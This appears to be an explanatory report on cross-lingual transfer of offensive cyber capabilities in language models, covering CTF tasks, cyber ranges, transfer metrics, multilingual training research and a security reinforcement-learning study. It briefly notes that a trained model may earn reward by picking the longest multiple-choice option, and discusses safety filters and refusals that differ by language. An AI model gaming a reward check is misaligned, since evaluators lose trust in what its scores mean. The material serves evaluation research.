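# Cross-lingual transfer of offensive cyber capabilities in language models

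## Offensive capability tests and the places where language enters them

Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a skill learned in one human language carries over to another. A language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text, including code and commands) may learn a skill mostly from English material and then perform it equally well, somewhat worse, or hardly at all when asked in Korean. The skill here is offensive cyber capability, meaning how well a model, alone or helping a person, can carry out steps of an attack on computer systems or their users.

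Developers and government institutes test models for offensive cyber capabilities, and the results inform decisions about who can access a model and under what restrictions. Most of this testing is in English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that public benchmarks for advanced cyber skills are concentrated in English (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Attackers and the organisations they target work in many languages, so the usefulness of an English score depends on how well it transfers to other languages. Understanding what could go wrong in that transfer requires knowing what the tests look like.

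### What evaluators put in front of a model

The easiest test to run is a multiple-choice quiz on subjects such as cryptography, network security or penetration testing. One such set, CyberMetric, has about 10,000 questions. A quiz can show what a model knows about security, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that models of the time got around 70% on knowledge questions but only 20–40% in multi-step contests where each side attacks its rivals' services while defending its own. The team works at Alias Robotics, a company that builds security agents. Newer models probably score higher, but the difference between knowing about security and applying that knowledge does not depend on the exact figures.

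Solving a capture-the-flag (CTF) task means finding a string, the flag, hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 40 such tasks from four competitions. Agents are language models that work in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until the task ends. Each task has a description of the goal, some starter files and an evaluator, a small program that checks the agent's answer against the stored flag. A CTF result can show whether an agent can find and exploit a particular weakness in isolation.

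Cybench also measures a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024 the best agents, working without hints, solved no task that had taken that team more than 11 minutes. Models have long since passed that limit. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTF tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

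Real intrusions exploit many weaknesses in sequence, so evaluators also build simulated networks, or cyber ranges. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A range can show whether an agent can carry out a long operation, but only against the defences its builders included.

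AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a later network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that the range has no real users or human responders, so an agent can succeed there without interacting with anyone in any language.

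Scores on ranges also depend on the budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models at different budgets and found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so a model given the same budget in each language may get less done in the languages that need more tokens.

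An uplift study measures how much a model improves what a person can do, by comparing people who have the model with people who have only search engines, manuals and ordinary tools. Such a study can show whether a model would make a given type of attacker more dangerous. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft from a company that sells evaluations, distinguishes models that only speed up capable operators from models that enable people to do work they could not do before. Language affects both sides of the comparison, because a Spanish-speaking novice has to understand the model's advice, and the baseline depends on what that novice could have found in Spanish without the model.

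### An invented task, from prompt to flag

In a made-up exercise, a lighthouse museum in Portugal keeps a locked archive containing the flag on a practice server.

The run begins with an instruction to open the archive and report the string stored in it. The instruction language is the human language in which this instruction is written, here Portuguese. A model that misreads the instruction may look for the wrong thing and submit, for example, the archive's label.

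The agent then works out what to do. In Cybench, each of the agent's responses contains a command along with a reflection, notes on the state of its plan, and a "thought", so much of the reasoning is ordinary prose. In the museum task, that prose may be in Portuguese, English, or a mixture of the two (which linguists call code-switching), but the command that lists the files in a folder is the same in every case.

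According to staff meeting minutes in the folder, the passphrase is the name of the oldest lighthouse in the collection, in lowercase and without accents. A catalogue lists the names and dates. If the agent tries a wrong name, the archive program returns an error message in Portuguese. The minutes, catalogue and error message are all in the environment language, which is the human language of the files, interfaces, documents and people the model encounters while working. An agent that overlooks "without accents" fails here even if it uses the terminal well.

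Two lighthouses in the catalogue have the same date. To find out which counts as the oldest, the agent has to ask a simulated museum volunteer over chat, so it must also write Portuguese that a colleague would answer. Most CTF tasks have no simulated people, or only crude ones. The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) includes a task with an email target, but the target opens every link it receives, so how well the agent writes barely affects the score. Language matters far more in a setting like Irregular's, where simulated employees differ in how cautious they are and the model has to pick out information from internal wikis and recorded meetings.

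The right name opens the archive. The agent then submits the string, and the run ends when the evaluator compares it with the stored one. An advantage of CTF scoring is that nobody has to grade Portuguese prose. Outside a CTF, the agent would also write a final report for whoever gave the instruction, and a garbled report can spoil sound technical work.

An evaluator can change the language in each of these places separately, and the choice affects what the test measures. Translating only the prompt alters a sentence or two, while the minutes, the catalogue, the error message and the volunteer all stay in English. In the example that Zhang and colleagues set out in full, the prompt mostly names a server and lists the files, which are mostly web code. Translating that prompt would test the instruction language and almost nothing else, so the result would not show how well the agent attacks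 a Korean or Portuguese organisation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, has run Cybench in Korean and Japanese translation.

The word "multilingual" can refer to programming languages or human languages. Many code benchmarks described as multilingual pose the same problems in Python, Java and Rust, with every instruction in English, so their scores don't measure how well a model handles Portuguese. LILT's *Multilingual Evaluation Surface*, a page from a translation company, ranks models on terminal-based coding tasks across ten human languages. A single program can contain both kinds of language, since its comments, variable names and error messages may be in Portuguese while its keywords stay as Python defines them. From here on, "language" on its own means a human language.

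### Ability and willingness

A model may fail the museum task because it can't do it or because it refuses to. Willingness is whether a model attempts a harmful request, regardless of whether it could complete it. Developers train models to refuse such requests and often add filters, but the training and the filters may not work equally well in every language.

A raw success rate depends on both a model's ability and its willingness to attempt the task. *3CB* counts refusals as failures and attributes the weak results of OpenAI's o1 models to aggressive safety filtering. Refusals can also reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose a model refuses half of the tasks in English and solves 80% of the rest, while in Portuguese it refuses none and solves 60%. It scores 40% in English and 60% in Portuguese, even though it is less capable in Portuguese (assuming the refused tasks were no harder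 than the others). AISI avoided this problem on Zero Energy by switching off the models' cyber safeguards, so its figures measure ability, not what a member of the public would get from the same models.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators spend on prompts, tools and attempts to bring out a model's best performance. In the *3CB* experiments, subtle changes to the prompt moved scores considerably. Translating a prompt also rewords it, so evaluators would want to know how much the score changes when the English is rephrased before attributing a drop to the language.

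### Two ways to state a loss

Suppose the evaluators have dealt with all that and have scores on matched tasks, which differ only in language. Let E be the English score and L the score in the other language.

language gap = E − L, in percentage points

transfer ratio = L ÷ E

The relative loss is 1 minus the transfer ratio, which is the same as the gap divided by E. Some invented round numbers show why the choice matters:

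| English score | Other language | Language gap | Transfer ratio | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 12 points | 0.88 | 12% |
| 60% | 48% | 12 points | 0.80 | 20% |
| 24% | 12% | 12 points | 0.50 | 50% |

The gap is 12 points in every row, but the model keeps most of its skill in the top row and loses half of its successes in the bottom row. A reader who sees only the gap cannot tell these cases apart.

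The ratio can also mislead, mostly when English successes are rare. If an agent solves 2 of 40 tasks in English and 1 of 40 in Portuguese, the ratio is 0.5 because of a single task, while the gap is only 2.5 percentage points. If the tasks are very easy, the model solves nearly all of them in both languages, which hides a loss that would appear on harder tasks. Readers need the English score and the number of tasks to interpret either the ratio or the gap.

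### Two opposed expectations

Many people would expect English scores to carry over almost fully to other languages, and the case for this seems strong for CTF tasks and ranges with little prose. Commands, protocols and most source code are the same whatever language the user writes in, and a misconfigured server is equally vulnerable. The instruction is often short, and the model can reason in English after reading a prompt in another language. The agent may also correct a small misunderstanding as it works, because a wrong command produces an error that it can read before trying again.

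The contrary expectation is that comprehension, planning and local knowledge all degrade outside English, and that attack skill declines with them. LILT claims outright that standard benchmarks hide the losses models suffer in every language except English. LILT has a commercial interest in that being true, and its coding tasks are only a proxy for offence, but the argument doesn't depend on LILT's evidence. An agent in the museum task has to notice a qualifying phrase in the minutes of a meeting. An agent writing to the staff of a real Portuguese company would have to know how colleagues there address one another and which institutions they deal with.

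Long operations could also magnify small losses. If an agent never failed a step in English but succeeded at only 95% of steps in another language, and could not recover from failures, it would complete a 32-step chain in that language about 19% of the time (0.95^32). Real agents can recover from some failures, so this figure is too low, but a ratio near 1 on short tasks does not guarantee the same ratio on a cyber range.

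Much of the disagreement is over how much of an attack consists of language. That varies with the attack, so both sides could be right about different tasks. Their predictions differ and can be tested. If the first view is correct, the transfer ratio should stay near 1 when the instruction changes language and drop little when the files and interfaces change too. On the second view, it should fall further with each part of the environment that changes from English to another language. The English score might also be an underestimate, since English-only tests may miss knowledge found mainly in other languages, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

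## How language models acquire and adapt multilingual ability

Whether a model's English score carries over to Korean depends partly on how the model learned Korean. It learns most of its Korean during pretraining, the long first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Developers usually include many languages in this collection rather than teaching them one at a time, and the model may or may not be able to use in Korean what it learned from English text. Nearly all research on this transfer uses text prediction, mathematics or general knowledge, so it can explain the mechanism but is only very indirect evidence about offensive cyber capability.

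### The language mix of the training text

English usually makes up most of the training mix. Only 8% of the tokens used to train Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, were not English, according to *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025). Text on the web is also skewed toward English. In MADLAD-400, a collection of web text in more than 400 languages, Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as many tokens as English. Researchers call languages with a lot of available training text high-resource and those with little low-resource. Some newer models cover far more languages. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Most developers don't publish how much text they used from each language.

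A model can also get better at one language by reading others, and Longpre and colleagues tried to measure by how much. They ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). From these they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The formula is

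loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the effective amount of data for the language in question, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the results. What is new here is the way they calculate D. It includes the language's own tokens, which count for less once the model starts seeing them repeatedly, plus tokens in other languages, weighted by how much they seem to help. With only the language's own text in D, the formula accounted for 70% of the variation in loss across multilingual models. Adding the other languages raised that to 98%.

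The same group also scored how much individual languages help each other. They compared a model trained on 42 billion tokens of a target language with one trained half on that language and half on another, and based the score on how many tokens the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss. If it needs 84 billion, the second language contributed nothing and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, the second language interfered and the score is −0.5. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages. At this model size (2 billion parameters), the typical pair interfered somewhat, but pairs that share a script interfered less (−0.23 on average) than pairs that don't (−0.39). The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. They also found that help is often one-sided, and that whether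 language A helps language B barely predicts whether B helps A.

Interference matters most when a model is small. Longpre and colleagues estimate that supporting four times as many languages, without the model getting worse at any of them, takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many total tokens, or about 3.8 times the computing power. Each language then needs 32% less text of its own, because text in the other languages makes up the difference. Large developers can afford this, which helps explain how one model can cover a hundred languages. But all of these results are about predicting web text, and a model could predict Swahili sentences well yet still be unable to perform tasks in Swahili that it can perform in English.

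### How text becomes tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokenisers build this vocabulary by starting with bytes, the units in which computers store text, and adding the sequences that occur most often in a sample. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other scripts remain split into several.

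Take the sentence "The door is locked." and its Korean equivalent, "문이 잠겨 있다." They are almost the same length in bytes, 19 for the English and 21 for the Korean (each of the six Korean syllable blocks takes three bytes). The number of tokens depends on the vocabulary. Here are the counts under three invented ones:

| What the vocabulary contains | English tokens | Korean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words, Korean only as single bytes | 5 | 21 |
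| Common English words, single Korean syllables | 5 | 9 |
| Common words in both languages | 5 | 4 |

The full stop counts as a token, and a space is part of the following word's token when the vocabulary contains that word. The top row is a worst case, and a developer who includes plenty of Korean in the sample will get a result closer to the bottom row. Still, an agent working in Korean with the first vocabulary would use up a fixed token budget about four times as fast on prose.

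Fragmented words also give the model extra work. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each transforming the numbers that represent the text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found that Arabic words broke into small fragments even with a tokeniser built from equal amounts of text in five languages. The first few layers of their models reassembled these words when they could have been processing meaning.

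Token counts can also make the languages look more different than they are. Barua and colleagues found that models did worst in the languages where their reasoning ran longest. For a model tuned on English examples, the correlation between length in tokens and accuracy was −0.82, but it shrank to −0.16 when they measured length in bytes. Much of the extra length in the harder languages came from the tokeniser splitting their text into more tokens.

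### Features that several languages share

A model that stored Korean and English separately would have to learn every skill twice. Harrasse and colleagues looked inside models for signs that languages share representations. They trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text depending on the model, and trained another model without English. They then used a second network to break down each model's activity into features, which are patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as a season or a day of the week. They scored each feature by which languages activated it, from 0 for only one language to 1 for all five equally.

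Features in the early layers mostly responded to a single language, while those in the middle layers responded to several. Near the output, features were language-specific again. This pattern held for every language mix, including the one without English, and for Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model, but it didn't appear in models with only four layers. Altering a handful of language features in the last layers could also replace one output language with another without changing the content.

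This suggests a simple process in which the early layers turn words into something like concepts, the middle layers work on those concepts, and the late layers put the result into the right language. A skill held in the middle layers would then be available from any language that the early layers convert well. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from tiny models completing phrases such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", a much simpler task than planning an intrusion.

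*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) traced subject-verb agreement (the reason English has "the dog barks" but "the dogs bark") through five families of models in 29 languages. The models often reused part of the same machinery across languages, but the extent varied, even for this basic grammar. They shared the most when both languages required the same grammatical operation. Whether the languages belonged to the same broad class mattered less.

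### Do models reason in English?

A stronger claim is that the model's middle layers work in English, or close to it. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) tested four open models with the logit lens, which shows the token a model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before their French equivalents. Small grammatical words such as "du" and "le" appeared without an English version first.

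Each of the four models wrote 720 sentences, and the study used the lens to count how often a word's English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers before the model produced the word. In Mandarin, the share ranged from 41% for Aya 23, which had the broadest language training of the four, to 71% for Gemma 2, which had the narrowest. The lens cannot distinguish English from the other language when a word is spelled the same in both, such as Dutch "water".

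The lens alone shows only a correlation, so the team also intervened on the model. They computed a direction inside the model that corresponds to a topic, such as animals, and added it while the model was writing in another language. Directions computed from English sentences steered the output better than those computed from sentences in the output language. This is the paper's best evidence because it shows that representations derived from English affect what the model writes in Dutch or German.

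The experiments show that these four models rely on representations closest to English when choosing words that carry meaning, but not that they compose English sentences internally. The lens always maps a representation to some token in the vocabulary, and a concept shared by all languages might be nearest to its English word simply because English dominated the training. Harrasse and colleagues' model trained without English also points to this possibility, since it still formed shared representations in its middle layers. They accept that models trained mostly on English may still favour it. The two groups interpret an earlier study by Wendler and colleagues (2024) differently, one as evidence for a language-neutral space and the other for an English-biased one.

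The tests also covered only everyday words, topics and capital cities in four languages besides English, and included no problem that takes several steps to solve. The dispute has limited bearing on whether attack skill transfers, because on either account the model stores a skill once and can reach it from several languages. Transfer then depends on how reliably the model can use the skill in a given language.

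### Where transfer breaks down

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace is often in English even when the question is in another language. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied where such models lose accuracy. They divided the work into understanding the question, reasoning in English, and writing the answer in the original language, and then fixed the stages one at a time.

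To fix understanding, they started the model's reasoning with a correct English translation of the question. To fix the final answer, they took the result straight from the reasoning trace. On the easiest part of a maths benchmark called Polymath, Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model scored as follows:

| Accuracy | English | Korean | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 96.5% | 90.7% | 69.9% | 29.3% |
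| Answer taken from the reasoning | 96.0% | 89.6% | 70.9% | 31.7% |
| English translation supplied | 95.2% | 93.1% | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| Both | 95.2% | 92.8% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

The language gap for Swahili is 67 points. Kang and colleagues divide it up by averaging what each fix gains on its own and what it gains on top of the other fix. This attributes about 59 points to understanding and 2 to writing the answer. They attribute the other 6 or so to reasoning, although that figure is just the remainder. In one Swahili problem, the model wrote that the text was confusing and then ignored the condition that one orange was bad. An agent that overlooked "without accents" in the museum's minutes would be making the same kind of mistake.

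Across ten languages and five models, reasoning performance had a 0.95 correlation with the quality of the model's translation into English. This fits the idea that the models have the reasoning skill but misunderstand the question. The effect is much weaker in high-resource languages, where there is less misunderstanding to fix. In Korean, translation recovered 2.4 points of a 5.8-point gap. Kang and colleagues tested fairly small models on problems a few sentences long, so frontier models and agents reading a folder full of documents may behave differently.

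Facts can fail to transfer between languages even when the model understands the question. *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) calls this the cross-lingual knowledge barrier. To test for it, the researchers mixed languages within each question of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, so that a model had to connect, say, a German question with an Italian answer. Translating the whole exam into one language is a weaker test, because the model may have learned the same fact separately in each language. GPT-4 scored 81.8% on the English test and 68.6% on the mixed-language version.

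Not all of that drop reflected a lack of knowledge. Models did worst when only the correct answer was in another language, and better than in plain English when only one of the wrong answers was. They seem to have avoided whichever option was in a different language from the rest. A cleaner experiment trained models, in English only, on facts about 200 fictional authors, so no model could have known the facts beforehand. The models still answered best in English. These results are from 2024, and newer models may well do better, but it remains useful to distinguish knowing a fact from recognising it in another language. For example, an agent that knows a software flaw from English advisories has to recognise it when a Korean manual describes it.

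A third problem arises when the model also has to write its reasoning in the other language. Barua and colleagues tested a family of DeepSeek models on competition maths in nine languages. When the models reasoned in English, they did about as well on questions in Chinese or French as on questions in English. In Japanese, Afrikaans, Thai and Latvian, the larger models stayed within roughly 10% of their English accuracy, but in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili, models of every size did much worse. When the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, had to reason in the language of the question, its accuracy fell by 28.8% on average. In every language it did no better than a model a quarter of its size reasoning in English.

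The kinds of mistakes also changed. In a 70-billion-parameter model, garbled output such as endless repetition accounted for 0.7% of errors when the model reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the target language. Kang and colleagues hardly saw this problem because their models were free to reason in English, so the two sets of findings don't conflict.

The performance lost by reasoning in a language other than English varies considerably between languages and depends on training. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found a difference of only 1 to 2 points among English, French and German. It also found that Chinese was not necessarily the best language to reason in for Chinese questions, even though the underlying model had seen a great deal of Chinese. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese, observed models reverting to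 English when told to reason in Japanese, but it also cites a training study that moved reasoning into German, French, Italian and Spanish with little loss. An evaluator who requires a model to "think in Korean" may therefore be measuring the effect of a restriction that no attacker would choose to impose.

### Adapting a model to another language

Developers, or anyone with an open model, can try to close these gaps afterwards. The main methods differ in what they change and what they need:

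| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | The model's parameters, through more next-token prediction | Raw text in the language or subject, usually billions of tokens |
| Translated instruction tuning | The model's parameters, through imitation of worked answers | Questions and answers in the target language, often machine-translated |
| Merging | Nothing by training: it combines the parameters of two finished models | A language-adapted and a skill-adapted model with the same starting point |
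| Translating the input first | Nothing in the model | A translator that is good enough in that language and subject |

Continued pretraining takes the most compute of these, but less than starting again. Longpre and colleagues compared training a 2-billion-parameter model on one language from scratch with continuing from a multilingual model. Continuing from the multilingual model gave lower loss until somewhere between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Many languages don't have that much text, so adaptation is the obvious choice for them. However, lower loss only shows that the model got better at the language, not whether any skill carried over to it.

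Barua and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, with a version that Alibaba had further pretrained on over a trillion tokens of maths text in English and Chinese. They gave both models the same extra training on 20,000 English reasoning traces, then tested them in nine other languages. When the questions were in those languages but the models reasoned in English, the maths version averaged 29.3% on competition problems and the general one 23.7%. When the models had to reason in the target language, the maths version averaged 1.7% and the general one 6.0%. On an easier test, the maths version's French score fell from 67.2% to 21.2%, and its Chinese score from 76.2% to 39.8%, even though the extra maths text included Chinese. The new skill therefore reached other languages only when the model reasoned in English, and the maths pretraining badly damaged its ability to reason in those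 languages directly.

Instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, works on a far smaller scale. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower set of examples. Barua and colleagues machine-translated 1,000 English reasoning traces into each target language, fine-tuned a separate copy of the pretrained model Qwen3-8B-Base for each, and compared these with a copy tuned on 20,000 English traces. All the copies had to reason in the target language. On a general knowledge and reasoning test, the copies tuned on translated traces scored higher than the English-tuned copy in Telugu (34.0% against 15.5%) and Marathi (40.0% against 31.5%), but lower in French (59.5% against 66.2%). A thousand examples can't teach a model much about dozens of subjects, so the gains in Telugu probably came from using knowledge the model already had. In French, which the model already handled well,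 20,000 English traces helped more than 1,000 French ones.

Even much heavier tuning does not fix the comprehension problem. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) describes specialist models that were each trained on 10 billion tokens in one language and reasoned in that language. Every non-English specialist still scored higher on questions in English, which its tuning had not included. The paper suggests that pretraining left the specialists better at understanding some languages than others.

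Another option is to train on text that mixes languages, so that the model has to connect them. Chua and colleagues report that such code-switched training narrowed the knowledge barrier even when the text was unrelated to the test. Park, Kim and colleagues have since applied reinforcement learning to mixed-language security tasks (*From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, 2026).

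Merging would suit someone who has, say, a model adapted to Korean and another adapted to security work in English, but no security data in Korean. In its simplest form it adds up the changes that each adaptation made to the shared starting model:

merged = base + a × (language model − base) + b × (skill model − base)

The weights a and b set how much of each adaptation to keep, and choosing them requires a small set of test questions. A variant, layer swapping, takes some layers from one model and the rest from the other. The findings on shared features suggest taking the outer layers from the language-adapted model and the middle layers from the skill-adapted one. Merging takes little compute, but it can't add an ability that neither original model has. If a Korean-adapted model still handles English questions better than Korean ones, the merged model will probably inherit that weakness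 through the outer layers. To show that a skill had transferred, the merged model would have to beat both original models on that skill in Korean, since matching the security model might only mean that the security model could already handle Korean.

Translating the input into English first requires no training. Kang and colleagues built a version that translates a question only when a detector finds signs that the model has misunderstood it. This raised average accuracy on the easy Polymath problems from 81.1% to 88.0% while translating about 20% of the questions. Translating all of them gave 89.4%. The model's ability was the same before and after, so the gain did not come from transferring skill between languages. The result is important for evaluators because a model that fails in Swahili may succeed when the question is translated, which any attacker can do. Translation is harder to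 apply to agents because they keep encountering new text as they work, and translating the initial instruction does not help them understand later text such as error messages.

### How current models score by language

On general knowledge, the newest models have almost closed the gap in widely spoken languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page in the company's documentation for developers, gives results on Global-MMLU, a version of the MMLU test in 42 languages. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score, which is the transfer ratio written as a percentage:

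| Model | Spanish | Korean | Japanese | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Haiku loses 13% of its English score in Yoruba, while Fable loses 1.5%. In an older edition of the page, Anthropic listed five models whose Yoruba scores ranged from 52.7% to 80.3% of their English scores. That edition used a different translation of the test, so comparing the two editions can't give an exact rate of improvement, but the difference is too large for the change in translation alone to explain.

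Anthropic reports these figures for its own models, running at their highest reasoning effort, and excludes up to 1.7% of the questions because safety filters blocked them or the model gave no answer. It publishes the ratios without the English scores, so a reader can't tell whether the test has become too easy to show a loss. Multiple-choice questions also include the correct answer among the options, so they are much less demanding than an agent's task of finding the relevant line in someone's meeting minutes.

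The ratio of Swahili to English scores also depends heavily on the model. Fable 5.2 scores 99% as high in Swahili as in English, but Qwen3-4B scored only 30% as high on Kang and colleagues' maths problems. The tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an attacker running a small open model on their own computer could easily face a language gap that tests of the best commercial models would miss.

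## Training on security text in English and testing in four other languages

Park and colleagues at NAVER Cloud and KAIST in Korea trained a small open model on English security text and tested it in Korean, Hindi, Japanese and Swahili. Their experiment is probably the most direct public test of whether security knowledge learned in one language carries over to others. But it is only a distant proxy for offensive cyber capability, because the model answered multiple-choice questions and did not carry out any attacks.

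The researchers mainly wanted to improve models in languages with little security text. To show that their method worked, they compared it with training in English alone, and that comparison matters most here.

### From an article to a question with a checkable answer

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model answers the same question many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely. The method suits maths and programming, where a program can compare two numbers or run code, but an article about email security has no answer to check.

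Park and colleagues got around this by cutting a piece out of each article and asking the model to recognise the missing piece. They started with about 500,000 documents from Primus, a collection of English security text from the company Trend Micro. The rest of the process was mostly automatic:

1. A language model picks a self-contained passage of 200–300 words, and within it a span of 50–100 words that contains the most important reasoning.
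2. A program checks that the span really appears in the passage and replaces it with a blank. If the span isn't there, the program tries again or discards the example.
3. The language model writes plausible wrong options, to make nine options in total.
4. During training, the model earns a reward only if it picks the original span.

This produced 207,048 questions. The researchers removed those that were too easy or drew very short responses, which left 43,705 for the security experiment. The model attempted each question 16 times. If all 16 attempts were right or all 16 were wrong, the question was skipped because there was no difference between attempts to learn from.

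### One question in three forms

One example is about Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which helps mail servers detect forged sender addresses. The passage describes SPF's purpose, but the explanation of how it works has been replaced with a blank. In the correct option, a domain's owner publishes a list of servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks the sender against this list. Most of the other options get a detail wrong, such as the type of record that holds the list.

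Here is the same fragment of the passage in three versions:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| English | an email authentication system used to verify that a message |
| Swahili | mfumo wa uthibitishaji wa barua pepe unaotumiwa kuhakiki kuwa ujumbe |
| Code-switched | mfumo wa uthibitishaji wa barua pepe used to verify kwamba ujumbe |

Park and colleagues mixed languages either by replacing words and phrases inside the passage, as in the last row, or by leaving the passage in one language and putting the options in the other. The correct option stayed the same in every version, so the same program could check the answer.

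In the SPF example, the right option is more than twice as long as any of the other eight, so a model could earn the reward by choosing the longest. At least one option marked wrong also describes SPF correctly. A single example can't show how common such flaws are, but the model may have partly learned how to take this kind of test.

### The versions that Park and colleagues compared

The security experiment used SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Park and colleagues trained several versions of it:

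- The baseline had general reinforcement learning on science, maths and instruction-following, but no security questions.
- The English-only version had the same general training plus the security questions in English.
- The translated version had the security questions in the target language instead.
- The bilingual version had a mixture of English questions and translated ones, but never both languages in one question.
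- The code-switched version had the bilingual mixture plus questions of both mixed types.

All the security-trained versions used the same underlying questions and the same proportion of general training, so they differed only in the language of the security material. Each training run took about 2,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, so the researchers used only small models.

They then tested every version on three existing sets of security questions: CyberMetric, SecEval and CTI-MCQ. CTI-MCQ covers threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods. SecEval has more than 2,000 questions in nine areas, including web and system security, according to *RedSage* (2026), a paper on a model specialised in security. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini translated all three sets into the four target languages.

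### Where English training helped

These are the average scores across the three tests:

| Language | Baseline | English only | Translated | Bilingual | Code-switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 50.2% | 54.6% | 58.5% | 55.8% | 61.5% |
| Hindi | 51.3% | 58.9% | 59.9% | 59.4% | 61.5% |
| Japanese | 59.2% | 59.9% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 61.8% |
| Swahili | 40.6% | 40.9% | 42.0% | 41.3% | 42.8% |

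Training on English security questions raised the Hindi score by 7.6 points and the Korean score by 4.4, so some of the training transferred to those languages. The Japanese score rose by only 0.7 and the Swahili score by 0.4. Park and colleagues repeated the Korean experiment with three random seeds, and the averages typically varied by up to half a point. The Japanese and Swahili gains may therefore be little more than noise.

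Japanese and Swahili scores probably failed to improve for different reasons. The baseline model averaged 64.9% in English. Its Japanese score was already 91% of that, which left little room to catch up, while its Swahili score was only 63%. On SecEval, every version scored between 25.8% and 28.6% in Swahili, roughly what guessing among four options would give if each question had one right answer. As Kang and colleagues found with maths, a model that misinterprets a Swahili question can't make much use of its knowledge.

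About two thirds of the Hindi gain came from SecEval, where the score rose from 39.2% to 54.6%. The English average rose by only 2.1 points after the same training. If the model had mainly learned new facts about security, English scores should have risen at least as much as Hindi scores. It seems more likely that the training helped the model apply what it already knew, or handle long multiple-choice questions, in Hindi.

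General training had a similar effect. SmolLM3 scored 46.1% in Korean before any reinforcement learning. The baseline's training in science, maths and following instructions included no security questions but raised this to 50.2%, nearly as large a gain as English security training then added. Comparing the English-only version with the original model would therefore make the benefit of the security text look about twice as large as it was.

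Code-switched training gave the best average in each of the four languages. Its lead over English-only training was 6.8 points in Korean but only about 2 in Japanese and Swahili. Much of the Korean lead comes from training on any Korean text, since the translated version produced more than half of the same improvement.

### A higher score can come with a lower transfer ratio

Park and colleagues publish matching English scores for the Korean and Swahili experiments, so it is possible to work out how the transfer ratio changed with training:

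| Training | Korean ratio | Swahili ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| General training (baseline) | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| English security questions | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Code-switched security questions | 0.90 | 0.60 |

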